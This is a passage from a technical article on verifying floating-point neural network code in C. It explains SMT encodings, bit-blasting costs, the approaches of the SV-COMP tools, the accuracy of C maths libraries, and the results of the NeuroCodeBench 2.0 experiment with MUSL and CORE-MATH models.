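        reach_error();
    return 0;
}
```

The verifier begins by replacing each function call with the function's body and each loop with k copies of its body. SoftSign has no loops, but an affine layer does. After the last copy, the verifier adds an assertion that the loop has finished. If that assertion can fail, k was too small. A tool that leaves out the assertion can miss any bug that first appears in pass k + 1. Loops in converted networks have fixed limits, so some k is always large enough for them.

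Next, the verifier gives every assignment its own variable. In C, `sum = sum + p` is an instruction, but a formula has no order of execution, so the old and new values need different names. Two passes of the loop in an affine layer become

sum₁ = sum₀ + W₀x₀

sum₂ = sum₁ + W₁x₁

Where two branches of the program meet, a conditional expression selects the value from the branch that ran.

Finally, the verifier joins all these equations with the assumptions and the negation of the assertion. Any solution is then an execution that violates the property. For SoftSign, the formula in SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers, is

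```
(define-sort F () (_ FloatingPoint 8 24))
(declare-const x1 F)  (declare-const x2 F)
(declare-const d1 F)  (declare-const d2 F)
(declare-const y1 F)  (declare-const y2 F)
(define-fun one () F ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 1.0))

; assumptions
(assert (not (or (fp.isNaN x1) (fp.isInfinite x1))))
(assert (not (or (fp.isNaN x2) (fp.isInfinite x2))))
(assert (fp.geq x2 x1))

; the two calls to softsign
(assert (= d1 (fp.add RNE (fp.abs x1) one)))
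(assert (= y1 (fp.div RNE x1 d1)))
(assert (= d2 (fp.add RNE (fp.abs x2) one)))
(assert (= y2 (fp.div RNE x2 d2)))

; negated assertion
(assert (not (fp.geq y2 y1)))
(check-sat)
```

Tinelli and Brain (2014) define the floating-point part of the language in *FloatingPoint*. It largely follows IEEE 754 and has a type for every exponent and significand length. Float32 has an 8-bit exponent and a 24-bit significand. Addition and division take a rounding mode, such as `RNE` (round to nearest, ties to even), but absolute value doesn't because it is always exact.

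If the solver returns "sat", it also supplies values for the variables, such as the pair of inputs near 15 described earlier, and the verifier reports them as a counterexample. If it returns "unsat", the program is safe, provided the loops were fully unrolled.

The formula uses two kinds of equality. SMT-LIB's plain `=` means "is the same value", so NaN equals NaN. `fp.eq` matches C's `==`, under which NaN is not equal to anything, even itself. Assignments must be encoded with `=`, because with `fp.eq` no solution could contain a NaN, and the verifier would miss every execution that produces one.

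A software verifier can also use different arithmetic from the program it checks. Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole (2020), in *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs*, recall that ESBMC originally represented floating-point numbers in fixed point, with a set number of digits after the binary point. ESBMC therefore accepted the assertion that 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, which is false in C's 64-bit format.

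### From arithmetic to Boolean circuits

Most solvers handle such a formula by bit-blasting. They represent each float32 variable as 32 Boolean variables and each operation as a circuit of logic gates, then pass the result to a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a Boolean formula. The circuits resemble those in a processor. Brain, Schanda and Sun (2019), in *Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems*, divide the work into four stages:

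1. Unpacking separates the sign, exponent and significand and usually restores the hidden leading 1.
2. The operation itself runs with extra bits. Multiplication adds the exponents and multiplies the significands, which gives up to 48 bits in float32. Addition first shifts the smaller number's significand to the right until the exponents match.
3. Rounding cuts the result back to 24 bits. It uses the first discarded bit (the guard bit) and a "sticky" bit that is 1 if any later discarded bit is 1. When the program adds 1 to the larger input in the SoftSign counterexample, the guard bit is 1 and the sticky bit is 0, which means an exact tie.
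4. Packing reassembles the number, or inserts the fixed pattern for infinity or NaN.

The circuit must cover every case, however rare. For example, when two nearly equal numbers cancel, the leading 1 of the result can be in almost any position, so each adder needs extra circuitry to find it and shift it back. Brain and colleagues calculate that a single addition can split into 125 cases, because each of the two operands belongs to one of five classes of number and there are five rounding modes.

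The cost of a multiplication is easy to estimate. Multiplying two 24-bit significands takes 24 × 24 = 576 AND gates to form the one-bit products, and about 550 one-bit adders to sum them. At five gates per adder, the total is about 3,300 gates before any rounding. Brillout, Kroening and Wahl (2009), in *Abstraction techniques for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, report 3,898 for this step in CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. Their slides give no unit, but the numbers presumably count gates or Boolean variables. For complete operations they report:

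| Format (stored fraction bits) | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1,035 | 1,048 |
| 23 bits, as in float32 | 2,554 | 6,250 |
| 52 bits, as in float64 | 5,153 | 25,104 |

The slides give 6,550 for float32 multiplication, but its three parts add up to 6,250. Rounding makes up more than half of the float32 addition. The multiplication becomes four times as large from float32 to float64 because the number of one-bit products grows with the square of the significand's length.

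One multiply-add in float32 therefore takes about 8,800 of these units. A fully connected layer with w inputs and w outputs has w² multiply-adds, so it takes roughly 8,800 w² units, which is 880,000 for a layer of width 10, 36 million for width 64 and 8.8 billion for width 1,000. These estimates are somewhat high because the weights are constants. Multiplying by a constant takes one row of adders for each 1 in its binary form, and a trained weight has about 12 ones among its 24 bits, which roughly halves the units needed for the significand product. Weights such as 0, 1 and 0.5 need far fewer units.

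### Why safety is harder to prove than a bug is to find

Formula size is only part of the difficulty. In *An Approximation Framework for Solvers and Decision Procedures*, Zeljić, Wintersteiger and Rümmer (2016) measured how the solver Z3 handles a simple controller that performs five float64 operations per loop iteration.

| Passes | Clauses | Time in Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96,000 | 1 s |
| 10 | 1.3 million | 27 s |
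| 20 | 2.6 million | 288 s |
| 50 | 6.6 million | 3,297 s |
| 100 | 13.3 million | over 1 hour |

The property is that the controller's output stays between −3 and 3 if its sensor reads between 18 and 22. It fails from the third pass on, because the output is 3.5 if the sensor reads 18 three times. When the number of passes increases from 10 to 50, the number of clauses grows fivefold and the solver's time grows more than a hundredfold. So a solver can take a long time to find a counterexample that an engineer can find by hand.

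Still, a solver looking for a counterexample can stop at the first one, and the engineer can check it by running the program. To prove safety, the solver has to rule out every assignment. Suppose the SoftSign property allowed the output to fall by up to 2^−22. As explained earlier, this weaker property follows in a few lines from the size of the two rounding errors. But the bit-blasted formula contains only gates, so a SAT solver has to exclude all 2^64 input pairs by deriving facts about individual bits.

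Gadelha and colleagues tested the effect of bit-blasting with ESBMC, which can send floating-point operations to a solver directly or bit-blast them first. With the solver MathSAT, ESBMC verified 414 of 466 floating-point programs when it sent the operations directly, but only 329 when it bit-blasted them. The 85 additional programs contained chains of multiplications. They suspect that MathSAT's own method exploits structure that bit-blasting destroys, but couldn't check because MathSAT is closed-source.

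Approximation can make the search faster. Brillout and colleagues alternate between two simplified versions of the formula, both with fewer bits. One forbids rounding, so it admits only executions whose results fit exactly in the shorter format, and any counterexample it yields is also a counterexample for the program. The other lets each operation return any value in a range around the correct result, so if it has no counterexample, neither does the program. If neither version gives an answer, the solver adds bits and tries again.

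This shortcut works badly for properties that are true over the reals and fail only because of rounding, which are the failures that make bit-level verification necessary. Without rounding, SoftSign always increases, so the version that forbids rounding can't contain the counterexample at any reduced precision. Brillout and colleagues make the same point about the statement that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

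### Other ways to analyse the program

Other methods avoid translating the whole program into one exact formula. They can raise false alarms if they include impossible executions, and they can miss bugs if they omit possible ones.

**Interval abstract interpretation** replaces each variable's exact set of possible values with an interval that contains them all. For SoftSign with x between 0 and 16, the denominator is between 1 and 17. The analysis divides the smallest numerator by the largest denominator and the largest numerator by the smallest denominator, which gives an output between 0 and 16. The true output is never above 0.95, but the analysis treats the numerator and denominator as independent even though both depend on x. If the property is that the output is at most 1, the analysis raises a false alarm. Splitting the input into 16 intervals of length 1 removes the false alarm, since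 on the interval from n to n + 1 the upper bound is (n + 1)/(1 + n) = 1. Splitting helps much less with the SoftSign harness, which compares two outputs, because intervals don't record that x₂ is at least x₁.

To remain sound for the program, the analysis must round its bounds outwards, as PyRAT does, or otherwise cover every rounding the program can perform. If it rounds inwards, it can miss bugs. *Reasoning about floating-point arithmetic with ACDCL* (Kroening, 2013) contrasts abstract interpretation, which scales well, with solvers, which are precise. Gadelha and colleagues cite Astrée, an abstract interpreter that accounts for all possible rounding errors, as an industrial success on Airbus flight control software.

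**Predicate abstraction** tracks only whether a few conditions on the program's state hold, such as whether y is at most 1. The verifier starts with very few conditions, so the error usually looks reachable at first. It then uses a solver to check whether the path it found to the error is possible in the real program. If so, the program is unsafe; otherwise, the verifier derives new conditions from the proof of impossibility and searches again. Because the abstraction ignores everything else about the state, it allows impossible executions, but the path check prevents them from causing false alarms. If the solver wrongly reports that a path is impossible, the verifier rules out a real execution and can miss a bug. On a program without loops, such as the SoftSign harness, the path check gives the solver almost the same problem as bounded model checking, so predicate abstraction saves little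 work.

**Symbolic execution** follows one path through the program at a time and collects the conditions under which the program takes it. Each query is smaller, but there may be too many to check. If ReLU is written as an `if` statement, each neuron can double the number of paths, so three hidden layers of 64 neurons can have up to 2^192 paths. The tool drops a path when its conditions contradict each other. It makes no approximations on the paths it explores, but if it runs out of time and still reports "safe", it may have missed a bug on a path it didn't explore.

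**k-induction** deals with loops that have no fixed limit, such as those in a controller that runs until someone switches it off. Consider this smoothing filter:

```c
float s = 0.0f;
while (1) {
    float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    __VERIFIER_assume(x >= -1.0f && x <= 1.0f);
    s = 0.5f * s + x;
    if (!(s <= 2.0f))
        reach_error();
}
```

Unrolling can't cover every pass, so the verifier proves that the property holds in the first k passes, and that whenever it holds in k consecutive passes, it also holds in the next one. Here k = 1 is enough to prove that s is at most 2 after every pass. After the first pass, s is at most 1. If s is at most 2 before a later pass, half of it is at most 1, and adding x gives at most 2. Rounding can't push the result above 2 because 2 is a float32 number.

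The second part of the proof starts from any state that satisfies the property, including states the program never reaches, so a failure there doesn't establish a bug. A verifier that reports one raises a false alarm. It should instead increase k or add known facts about the loop. If the verifier leaves a variable at its initial value when the loop can change it, the proof covers too few states, and the verifier can declare an unsafe program safe.

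### What kind of tool each verifier is

SV-COMP 2024, the edition whose settings Manino and colleagues used, evaluated 59 verification systems, according to Beyer (2024), in *State of the Art in Software Verification and Witness Validation*. Manino and colleagues chose eight tools for their study. Most combine several methods:

| Verifier | Main approach |
|---|---|
| CBMC | bounded model checking, with its own floating-point circuits and a SAT solver |
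| ESBMC | bounded model checking with gradually increasing bounds, and k-induction, using SMT solvers |
| Pinaka | symbolic execution built on CBMC, which reuses the SAT solver's earlier work |
| 2LS | bounded model checking, k-induction and abstract interpretation combined, using a SAT solver |
| CPAchecker | a framework of analyses that includes predicate abstraction, k-induction and tracking of concrete values |
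| PeSCo | CPAchecker's analyses, in an order that a trained model predicts for each program |
| Ultimate Automizer | abstraction refinement, which generalises the proof that one path is impossible to many similar paths |
| DIVINE | exploration of the program's states one by one in compiled LLVM code, with symbolic values for unknown inputs |

Several of these tools share code. ESBMC began in 2008 as a copy of CBMC's code, Pinaka and 2LS use CBMC's framework, and PeSCo runs CPAchecker. One fault in shared code can affect several tools, so their agreement on "safe" is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent tools.

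Tools also need a rule for cases where the C standard doesn't define a result. If a floating-point number doesn't fit the integer type it is converted to, ESBMC's circuits return an arbitrary integer. This covers both the Intel and the ARM behaviour described earlier, so it can't hide a bug on either processor, but it can produce a counterexample that neither would reproduce.

### Why the methods for real-valued networks do not carry over

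Real-valued verifiers handle much larger networks because f has a simple structure. Once the verifier has decided which ReLUs are active, the whole network is one linear function, and linear programming can find its extreme values efficiently. The linear bounds described earlier take care of any ReLUs it hasn't decided. It can also combine affine layers by multiplying their matrices:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

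One bound computed in this way applies to a whole region of inputs, which the verifier can often discard without examining it further.

In floating point, the two sides of this equation can differ, as in the network that Jia and Rinard built to mislead CROWN. The program also remains nonlinear after the verifier fixes whether each ReLU is active, because every rounded operation is a step function. A ReLU has only two linear pieces, but rounding to float32 has 2^23 steps (over eight million) between 1 and 2 alone, so branching on each step would be infeasible.

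Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) argue in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that linear programming becomes extremely inefficient for quantised networks, which calculate with short fixed-point numbers, often 8 bits long, because the networks' activation functions break up into so many flat pieces. A verifier can keep its linear bounds by adding an allowance for rounding, but it then no longer models the program exactly and may fail to prove a true property that holds by a small margin.

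Bounds can still help a bit-level solver. Henzinger and colleagues first computed each neuron's range by abstract interpretation. They then removed neurons whose state was certain, gave each remaining number only as many bits as its range required, and eliminated redundant calculations. Together these steps made verification up to a thousand times faster than with earlier tools for quantised networks.

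### Is the exact problem harder in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues also argued that exact verification is harder in principle for quantised networks than for networks over the reals. Deciding whether a ReLU network over the reals can violate a specification is NP-complete when the constraints on inputs and outputs are linear. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers all have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. Henzinger and colleagues proved that for quantised networks the problem is PSPACE-hard if the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and most researchers believe they are harder than those in NP.

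The proof translates logical statements of the form "for every a there is a b such that…" into networks in which a single neuron must be able to hold a 2^k-bit number, enough for a truth table over k variables. The problem description stays short because it gives the number's bit length in binary, which takes only k + 1 digits. A 32-bit number can hold a truth table over just five variables, so the construction has little bearing on float32.

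Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out the different cases for ReLU networks:

| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-level specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | NP-complete | not considered |
| Network already stored in a given format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Format chosen as part of the problem: fixed point, or floating point with a constant exponent length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
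| Format chosen as part of the problem: floating point in general | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

They attribute the extra difficulty to the richer specifications and not to quantisation, but their table shows that it requires both a bit-level specification and a number format of unlimited length. Float32 has a fixed length, so verifying a float32 network is NP-complete even with a bit-level specification, the same complexity class as verification over the reals. Manino and colleagues mention signs that real-valued verifiers may be solving a fundamentally easier problem, but these results don't support that for a fixed format.

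The certificates differ, however. In float32, the certificate for a violation is the input itself, and checking it means running the network. Over the reals, it is the list of active ReLUs, and checking it means solving a linear program. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so there are at most 2^160 float32 inputs but up to 2^300 lists. In the worst case, searching the inputs would therefore be shorter. Real-valued verifiers are faster in practice because linear bounds let them discard most of the search at once, which complexity classes don't measure. Alsmann and colleagues are right that sound tools for quantised networks face no new theoretical barrier, but such tools may still be slow.

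### Floating-point solvers today

Bit-blasting is still the standard method. *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (October 2026) lists Z3, cvc5 and MathSAT5 among the mature solvers that mainly rely on it. Niemetz warns in *Tackling Scalability Issues in Bit-Vector Reasoning* (2024) that arithmetic circuits can overwhelm a SAT solver at lengths as short as 32 bits. Niemetz and colleagues built one remedy into the solver Bitwuzla, which first treats multiplications and divisions as unknown functions with a few known properties, then adds more properties as needed, and builds the full circuit only as a last resort.

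A solver's performance depends heavily on the quality of its circuits. Brain and colleagues wrote SymFPU, a library of floating-point circuits that keeps numbers unpacked between operations and marks infinity, NaN and zero with separate flags. With SymFPU, the solver CVC4 solved the most problems in nearly all of their benchmark sets. Bitwuzla also uses the library (Niemetz and Preiner, 2020, *Bitwuzla at the SMT-COMP 2020*).

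A version of MathSAT that reasons with intervals did best on 214 problems that other researchers had designed to be hard for bit-blasting. It solved 69% within a minute, compared with 61% for CVC4 and 33% for Z3. Between them, the tested solvers solved 89%, so running several side by side is worthwhile.

The same study found hundreds of bugs across the existing solvers, which had caused tens of thousands of wrong answers. Developers have had years to fix them, but a verifier can only be as reliable as its solver. Running the program on the supposed counterexample exposes a wrong "sat" answer. A wrong "unsat" answer is harder to catch, because the verifier then reports that an unsafe program is safe and its output contains no sign of the error.

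Some newer solvers treat the formula as an optimisation problem. They construct a function that is zero exactly when all the constraints hold, then try to minimise it by running ordinary floating-point code. *parSAT* (2025) does this on several processor cores at once to handle nonlinear floating-point constraints, on which conventional solvers remain limited. This approach can find counterexamples quickly but generally can't prove that none exists, so *parSAT* proposes combining it with a conventional solver.

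None of this helps with functions that the solver's language lacks. SMT-LIB's floating-point theory, for example, has a square root but no exponential, logarithm or sine. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes how CopilotVerifier, a tool for checking generated monitoring code, avoids the problem by treating every floating-point operation as an unknown function by default. It can then prove that two programs agree if they apply the same operations to the same values, but the proof may fail if a compiler rearranges the arithmetic. This approach can't prove a property such as tanh(x) ≤ 1, because an unknown function could return 2. The verifier would need a definition of `tanhf`, which the C program only calls by name.

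## The C maths library and what verifiers assume about it

The code for functions such as `tanhf` is in the maths library, which differs between systems and which the linker attaches later. Neural networks call such functions often. Softmax and the logistic function need an exponential, the activation function GELU needs the error function erf, and layer normalisation needs a square root. A verifier must make an assumption about what each call returns, and a poor assumption can make its verdict wrong.

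### What the standards require

IEEE 754 requires correctly rounded basic arithmetic, square root and fused multiply-add, but it only recommends functions such as the exponential, logarithm, sine and tanh. A function offered as the recommended IEEE 754 version must also be correctly rounded, but C's library functions are not offered as IEEE 754 versions. Manino and colleagues point out that the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of library functions, and formally even of +, −, × and ÷, to each implementation. An optional annex requires the basic operations and square root to follow IEEE 754, but not functions such as the exponential.

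Two systems that both conform to C can therefore give different verdicts on one program. The number e is about 2.7182818285, and its float32 neighbours are 2.7182817459 and 2.7182819843. A correctly rounded `expf(1.0f)` returns the lower one because it is closer. A library with errors of up to one ulp may return the upper one. Suppose a program asserts

`expf(1.0f) <= 2.7182818f`

The compiler rounds the constant to 2.7182817459, so the assertion holds with the first library and fails with the second, even if the source, compiler and processor are the same.

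The C23 standard moves closer to IEEE 754. It reserves names that begin with `cr_`, such as `cr_exp`, for correctly rounded functions (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026, *Ziv*), but reserving a name does not require a library to supply the function. The next IEEE floating-point standard will probably require correct rounding for a core set of functions, as the survey *Correctly rounded evaluation of a function* recommends.

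### Why the last bit varies

A processor can add two numbers exactly and then round, but no finite calculation gives e^x exactly for most x. Lee and colleagues describe one common way to approximate it:

1. Find the whole number k for which k × (ln 2)/4096 is closest to x, and call the remainder r. It is at most about 0.000085 in size.
2. Write k as 4096i + j, with j between 0 and 4,095, and read 2^(j/4096) from a table.
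3. Approximate e^r with a short polynomial, such as 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6.
4. Multiply 2^i, the table entry and the polynomial together.

For x = 1, k is 5,909, so i is 1, j is 1,813 and r is about 0.0000472. The table entry is about 1.35908. Doubling it and multiplying by e^r gives e. Libraries use different tables, polynomials and intermediate precisions, so their results can differ in the last bit.

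Correct rounding is difficult because the exact value can be extremely close to the halfway point between two representable numbers. In four-digit decimal arithmetic, for example, e^1.626 is 5.083499996…, which should round to 5.083. An approximation with an error of up to 10^−8 could fall on either side of the halfway point, 5.0835, so a library that rounds it might return 5.084 instead.

Ziv's method solves this by first computing a quick approximation with a known error bound. If every value within that bound rounds to the same number, the function returns that number. Otherwise it starts again with more precision. The slow path rarely runs, but a verifier given the source code must analyse it too.

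Maths library developers can test a function of one float32 variable on every possible input, because there are only 2^32 of them, about 4.3 billion. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for float64.

### What current libraries guarantee

CORE-MATH, a free library of correctly rounded functions, offers the strongest guarantee of the libraries discussed here. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) describes CORE-MATH's float32 functions of one variable as correctly rounded. For float64 functions and float32 functions of two variables, the library either returns a correctly rounded result or prints an error message when it meets a hard case that its developers had not found.

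MUSL, a compact C library, guarantees a correctly rounded `sqrtf`. Its documentation says only that other functions should have a small error, but some errors are large. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2026) reports that MUSL's float64 `acosh` returns about 8.23 instead of NaN for one input near −2.5 million. Networks rarely use `acosh`, but an allowance of a few ulps would not cover an error of this kind.

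The GNU C Library, which most Linux systems use, is gradually adopting CORE-MATH's code. Version 2.41 added correctly rounded float32 versions of 23 functions, including `tanhf` and `erff`, but not `expf`, `logf`, `sinf` or `cosf`. According to a comment in its *s_cosf.c*, the cosine's largest error is 0.5607 ulp, just above the 0.5 that correct rounding allows. So a proof about tanh may still hold when one library is swapped for another, even if a proof about softmax, which uses `expf`, doesn't.

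These guarantees used to be weaker. *RLIBM-32* (2021) found that several float32 functions in the GNU library returned incorrectly rounded results for several million inputs, roughly one in a thousand. Newer code can have other faults. *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available* (Huettel, July 2026) announced a correctly rounded float64 tanh. Three weeks later, Zeckma (2026) submitted a patch for that version that includes a fix for a crash in tanh.

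Some libraries let the programmer choose between an ordinary function and a correctly rounded one. Gladman and colleagues note that Intel's now offers both `log` and the correctly rounded `cr_log`. A program that calls `cr_log` gets the same result from it on every system that implements it correctly, so a proof about the program doesn't depend on the library's version.

### Four ways to treat a call

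Consider a harness with two cosines:

```c
int main(void) {
    float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    __VERIFIER_assume(isfinite(x));
    float a = cosf(x);
    float b = cosf(-x);
    if (!(a <= 1.0f && a == b))
        reach_error();
    return 0;
}
```

The program is safe with a correctly rounded `cosf`, because cosine never exceeds 1 and is symmetric around zero. The verdict depends on how the verifier treats the two calls:

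| Treatment of `cosf` | Verdict | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the program | unknown | none |
| Return any float | unsafe | x = 0, a = 7, b = 7 |
| Return any float from −1 to 1 | unsafe | x = 0, a = 1, b = 0.5 |
| Analyse an operational model | safe, if the solver finishes | none |

Both counterexamples are spurious, because running the program with x = 0 gives a = b = 1. The range rules out a = 7, but it doesn't connect one call with another, so the verifier still can't prove symmetry, or that a function never decreases.

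The safest way for a verifier to handle a maths library function is to refuse to give a verdict, and several tools do this. 2LS has a built-in list of names, including cos, exp, log, tanh and erf, and answers "unknown" when it finds one. CPAchecker and PeSCo stop with an error message listing `tanhf` as an unsupported arithmetic function. Ultimate Automizer approximates `tanhf`, but if the approximation prevents a proof, it reports this and answers "unknown".

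Modelling a maths function as returning any float never hides a violation, because the function's actual result is always among the possibilities. A "safe" verdict therefore holds for every maths library, including future versions. This approach is useful when the program doesn't rely on the function's accuracy, for instance because it limits the output of `tanhf` to the range from −1 to 1 before using it. For most other properties, it produces false alarms.

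Assuming a range for a maths function's result reduces false alarms, but the assumption has to allow for special values. The cosine of infinity is NaN, so a verifier that assumes `cosf` always returns a number between −1 and 1 would miss a NaN that the real program passes on.

CBMC uses both of these treatments. Manino and colleagues found that most of its library calls return an arbitrary float, sometimes within a range, such as −1 to 1 for `cosf`. Diffblue's *CProver manual* says the tool's support for elementary functions is very limited. A newer version gives a value for the exponential, but the library test in CBMC's *main.c* accepts anything between 2.713 and 2.886 for e. Because that allows a value up to 6% too high, passing the test is little evidence that a verdict about softmax is right.

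An operational model gives the verifier actual code to analyse. ESBMC uses parts of MUSL this way. The proof is about that code, so it applies to the product only if the product's maths library returns the same results.

### The experiment with MUSL and CORE-MATH

Manino and colleagues tested all eight tools to see whether operational models would improve their verdicts. They ran NeuroCodeBench 2.0 without added models, then with MUSL's functions in each file, and then with CORE-MATH's. Each run was limited to 900 seconds of processor time. Of the benchmark's 912 programs, 180 call functions such as the exponential, logarithm, square root or tanh.

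The CORE-MATH library has no square root, and the researchers left out its `sinf` and `cosf` because those functions use 128-bit arithmetic, which most of the verifiers don't support. SMT-LIB has its own square root, which makes the missing one less important.

On the 180 programs, the number of definite verdicts ("safe" or "unsafe", right or wrong) changed sharply:

| Verifier | No added model | MUSL | CORE-MATH |
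|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 169 | 57 | 120 |
| Pinaka | 127 | 58 | 67 |
| ESBMC | 66 | 54 | 35 |
| Ultimate Automizer | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 3 | 37 | 7 |
| 2LS | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CPAchecker | 0 | 27 | 4 |
| DIVINE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More verdicts are not necessarily better, since many of CBMC's 169 were wrong. The results over the full benchmark separate correct verdicts from wrong ones:

| Verifier | No added model: correct / wrong | MUSL: correct / wrong | CORE-MATH: correct / wrong |
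|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |
| Ultimate Automizer | 36 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2LS | 14 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With MUSL, correct verdicts across the eight tools fell from 793 to 716, which supports the statement in the study's abstract that the models lead to no visible improvement. But that statement leaves out the drop in errors for two of the three tools that solve the most programs. The share of definite verdicts that were wrong fell from 25% without a model to 7% with MUSL for CBMC, and from 42% to 4% for Pinaka.

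CBMC's improvement on library calls was probably even larger than these figures indicate. Of its original 121 errors, 24 were on ReLU networks that call none of these functions, so a model of `expf` could hardly have corrected them. Those 24 therefore likely account for nearly all of the 25 errors that remained with MUSL.

PeSCo got worse. Its wrong "safe" verdicts rose from 10 to 27, and its wrong "unsafe" verdicts rose from 0 to 18. The additional wrong "safe" verdicts are the most serious result of the experiment because they are harder to detect than wrong "unsafe" ones.

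### Why the models helped some tools and not others

CBMC and Pinaka improved with MUSL's code in the file because the solver could no longer assign an impossible value to an exponential. Manino and colleagues inspected CBMC's counterexamples and attributed a large majority of its errors to library functions that could return almost anything. Pinaka gives no counterexamples to inspect, but it uses CBMC's framework and made errors on the same kinds of programs. Including MUSL's code also gave the solver much more to analyse, and on many programs neither tool reached a verdict.

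The drawback of the extra code is clearest with ESBMC, which already had models for some functions and so had little to gain. With MUSL, it returned 15 fewer correct verdicts and timed out 12 more times. With CORE-MATH, it returned 31 fewer correct verdicts and timed out 31 more times. The researchers ran the programs on the inputs ESBMC had given and confirmed that its three errors with MUSL were spurious counterexamples.

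CORE-MATH was harder than MUSL for several tools to analyse, probably because many of its float32 functions calculate in float64 and round at the end. This is a common way to gain accuracy. The float32 cosine in FreeBSD, for example, begins by converting its input to float64. The conversion takes little time on a processor, but it makes a bit-blasted formula much larger.

Library code also manipulates numbers in ways that ordinary network code does not. The float64 exponential in musl (2018) reads values from a table and handles part of the result as a bit pattern. A verifier has to treat the same 64 bits as both a floating-point number and an integer, and a mistake in doing so can make either verdict wrong. This might explain the new errors from CPAchecker and PeSCo, which share code, but the study doesn't establish a cause.

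Alternatively, some of those verdicts may have been right. Manino and colleagues set the benchmark's expected answers assuming that library functions round correctly, which MUSL does not guarantee. A program that is safe with a correctly rounded `expf` may be unsafe with MUSL's. CPAchecker made no errors with CORE-MATH, which fits this explanation, but it gave only four definite verdicts on the 180 programs in that run. CBMC gave 57 verdicts on those programs with the same MUSL code, and hardly any seem to have disagreed with the expected answers, which counts against the explanation.

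Several tools could not use the models at all. Ultimate Automizer failed on unsupported functions in the added code, even for ReLU-only networks, which never call that code. DIVINE returned "unknown" for all 912 programs with either library, and 2LS did the same with MUSL. CPAchecker still rejected calls to `tanhf` by name, although the definition was now in the same file. Renaming the function might avoid this, but the researchers kept changes to a minimum because they were testing the tools as an expert user would find them.

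For an engineer building one product, the simplest way to make an operational model match the product is to compile the model's source into it, so that the verifier and the processor use the same `expf`. For float32 functions of one variable, the engineer can also run the library on all 2^32 inputs to establish a fact such as "the result is never negative or NaN unless the input is NaN". The verifier can then use that fact in place of the code, which keeps the formula small.

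Researchers can also prove facts about a library once, so that others don't have to analyse its code for each network. In *On Automatically Proving the Correctness of math.h Implementations*, Lee, Sharma and Aiken (2018) did this for functions in Intel's library, using optimisation problems that computer algebra systems could solve. Their proofs bound the distance between the computed result and the true one. A bit-level solver can't use such a bound directly, because it has no true exponential to compare with. The verifier would also need to reason about the real-valued function.

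## A benchmark whose answers are known in advance

In the experiment with library models, Manino and colleagues could tell correct verdicts from wrong ones because they had worked out the right answer for nearly every program without relying on a verifier. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, is useful only to the extent that those answers are right for the C programs.

### Why verifiers can't supply the answers

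If every tool in VNN-COMP misses the same counterexample, the organisers count all their "safe" verdicts as correct. Treating one tool's verdicts as the truth is worse, because researchers then measure agreement with that tool and penalise any tool that improves on it. Manino and colleagues criticised earlier work on neural network code for doing this. SV-COMP requires tools to produce evidence that other programs can check, but those programs are also verifiers and may get floating-point arithmetic wrong too. Manino and colleagues therefore scored tools only against answers they had established separately.

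One way to know the answers in advance is to plant counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a test for real-valued verifiers, does this with 26 networks trained to be wrong at chosen inputs and right at most others. Standard attacks should therefore miss the 206 planted counterexamples, and a verifier is wrong if it declares a property safe when one of them violates it. Planted counterexamples can't expose a false "unsafe" verdict, because that requires properties known to be true.

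NeuroCodeBench 2.0 contains both kinds in nearly equal numbers, so a tool that guesses will be right only about half the time:

| Category | Safe | Unsafe | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths functions | 42 | 16 | exhaustive testing |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | exhaustive testing |
| Neural layers | 43 | 43 | construction |
| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | construction |
| SAT ReLU networks | 48 | 48 | construction |
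| Polynomial approximation | 48 | 48 | exhaustive testing |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | construction |
| Probability density | 22 | 13 | VNN-COMP, with counterexamples rerun |
| Reinforcement learning | 103 | 193 | VNN-COMP, with counterexamples rerun |
| Total | 450 | 462 | |

The programs range from a single call to `expf` to a network with about 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues chose this range so that even a small improvement in a verifier would let it solve a few more programs.

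### Testing every input

A computer can test a function of one float32 input on all 2^32 values, which takes 43 seconds at 100 million calls per second. The test runs the program itself, so the result includes any effects of rounding, overflow and NaN.

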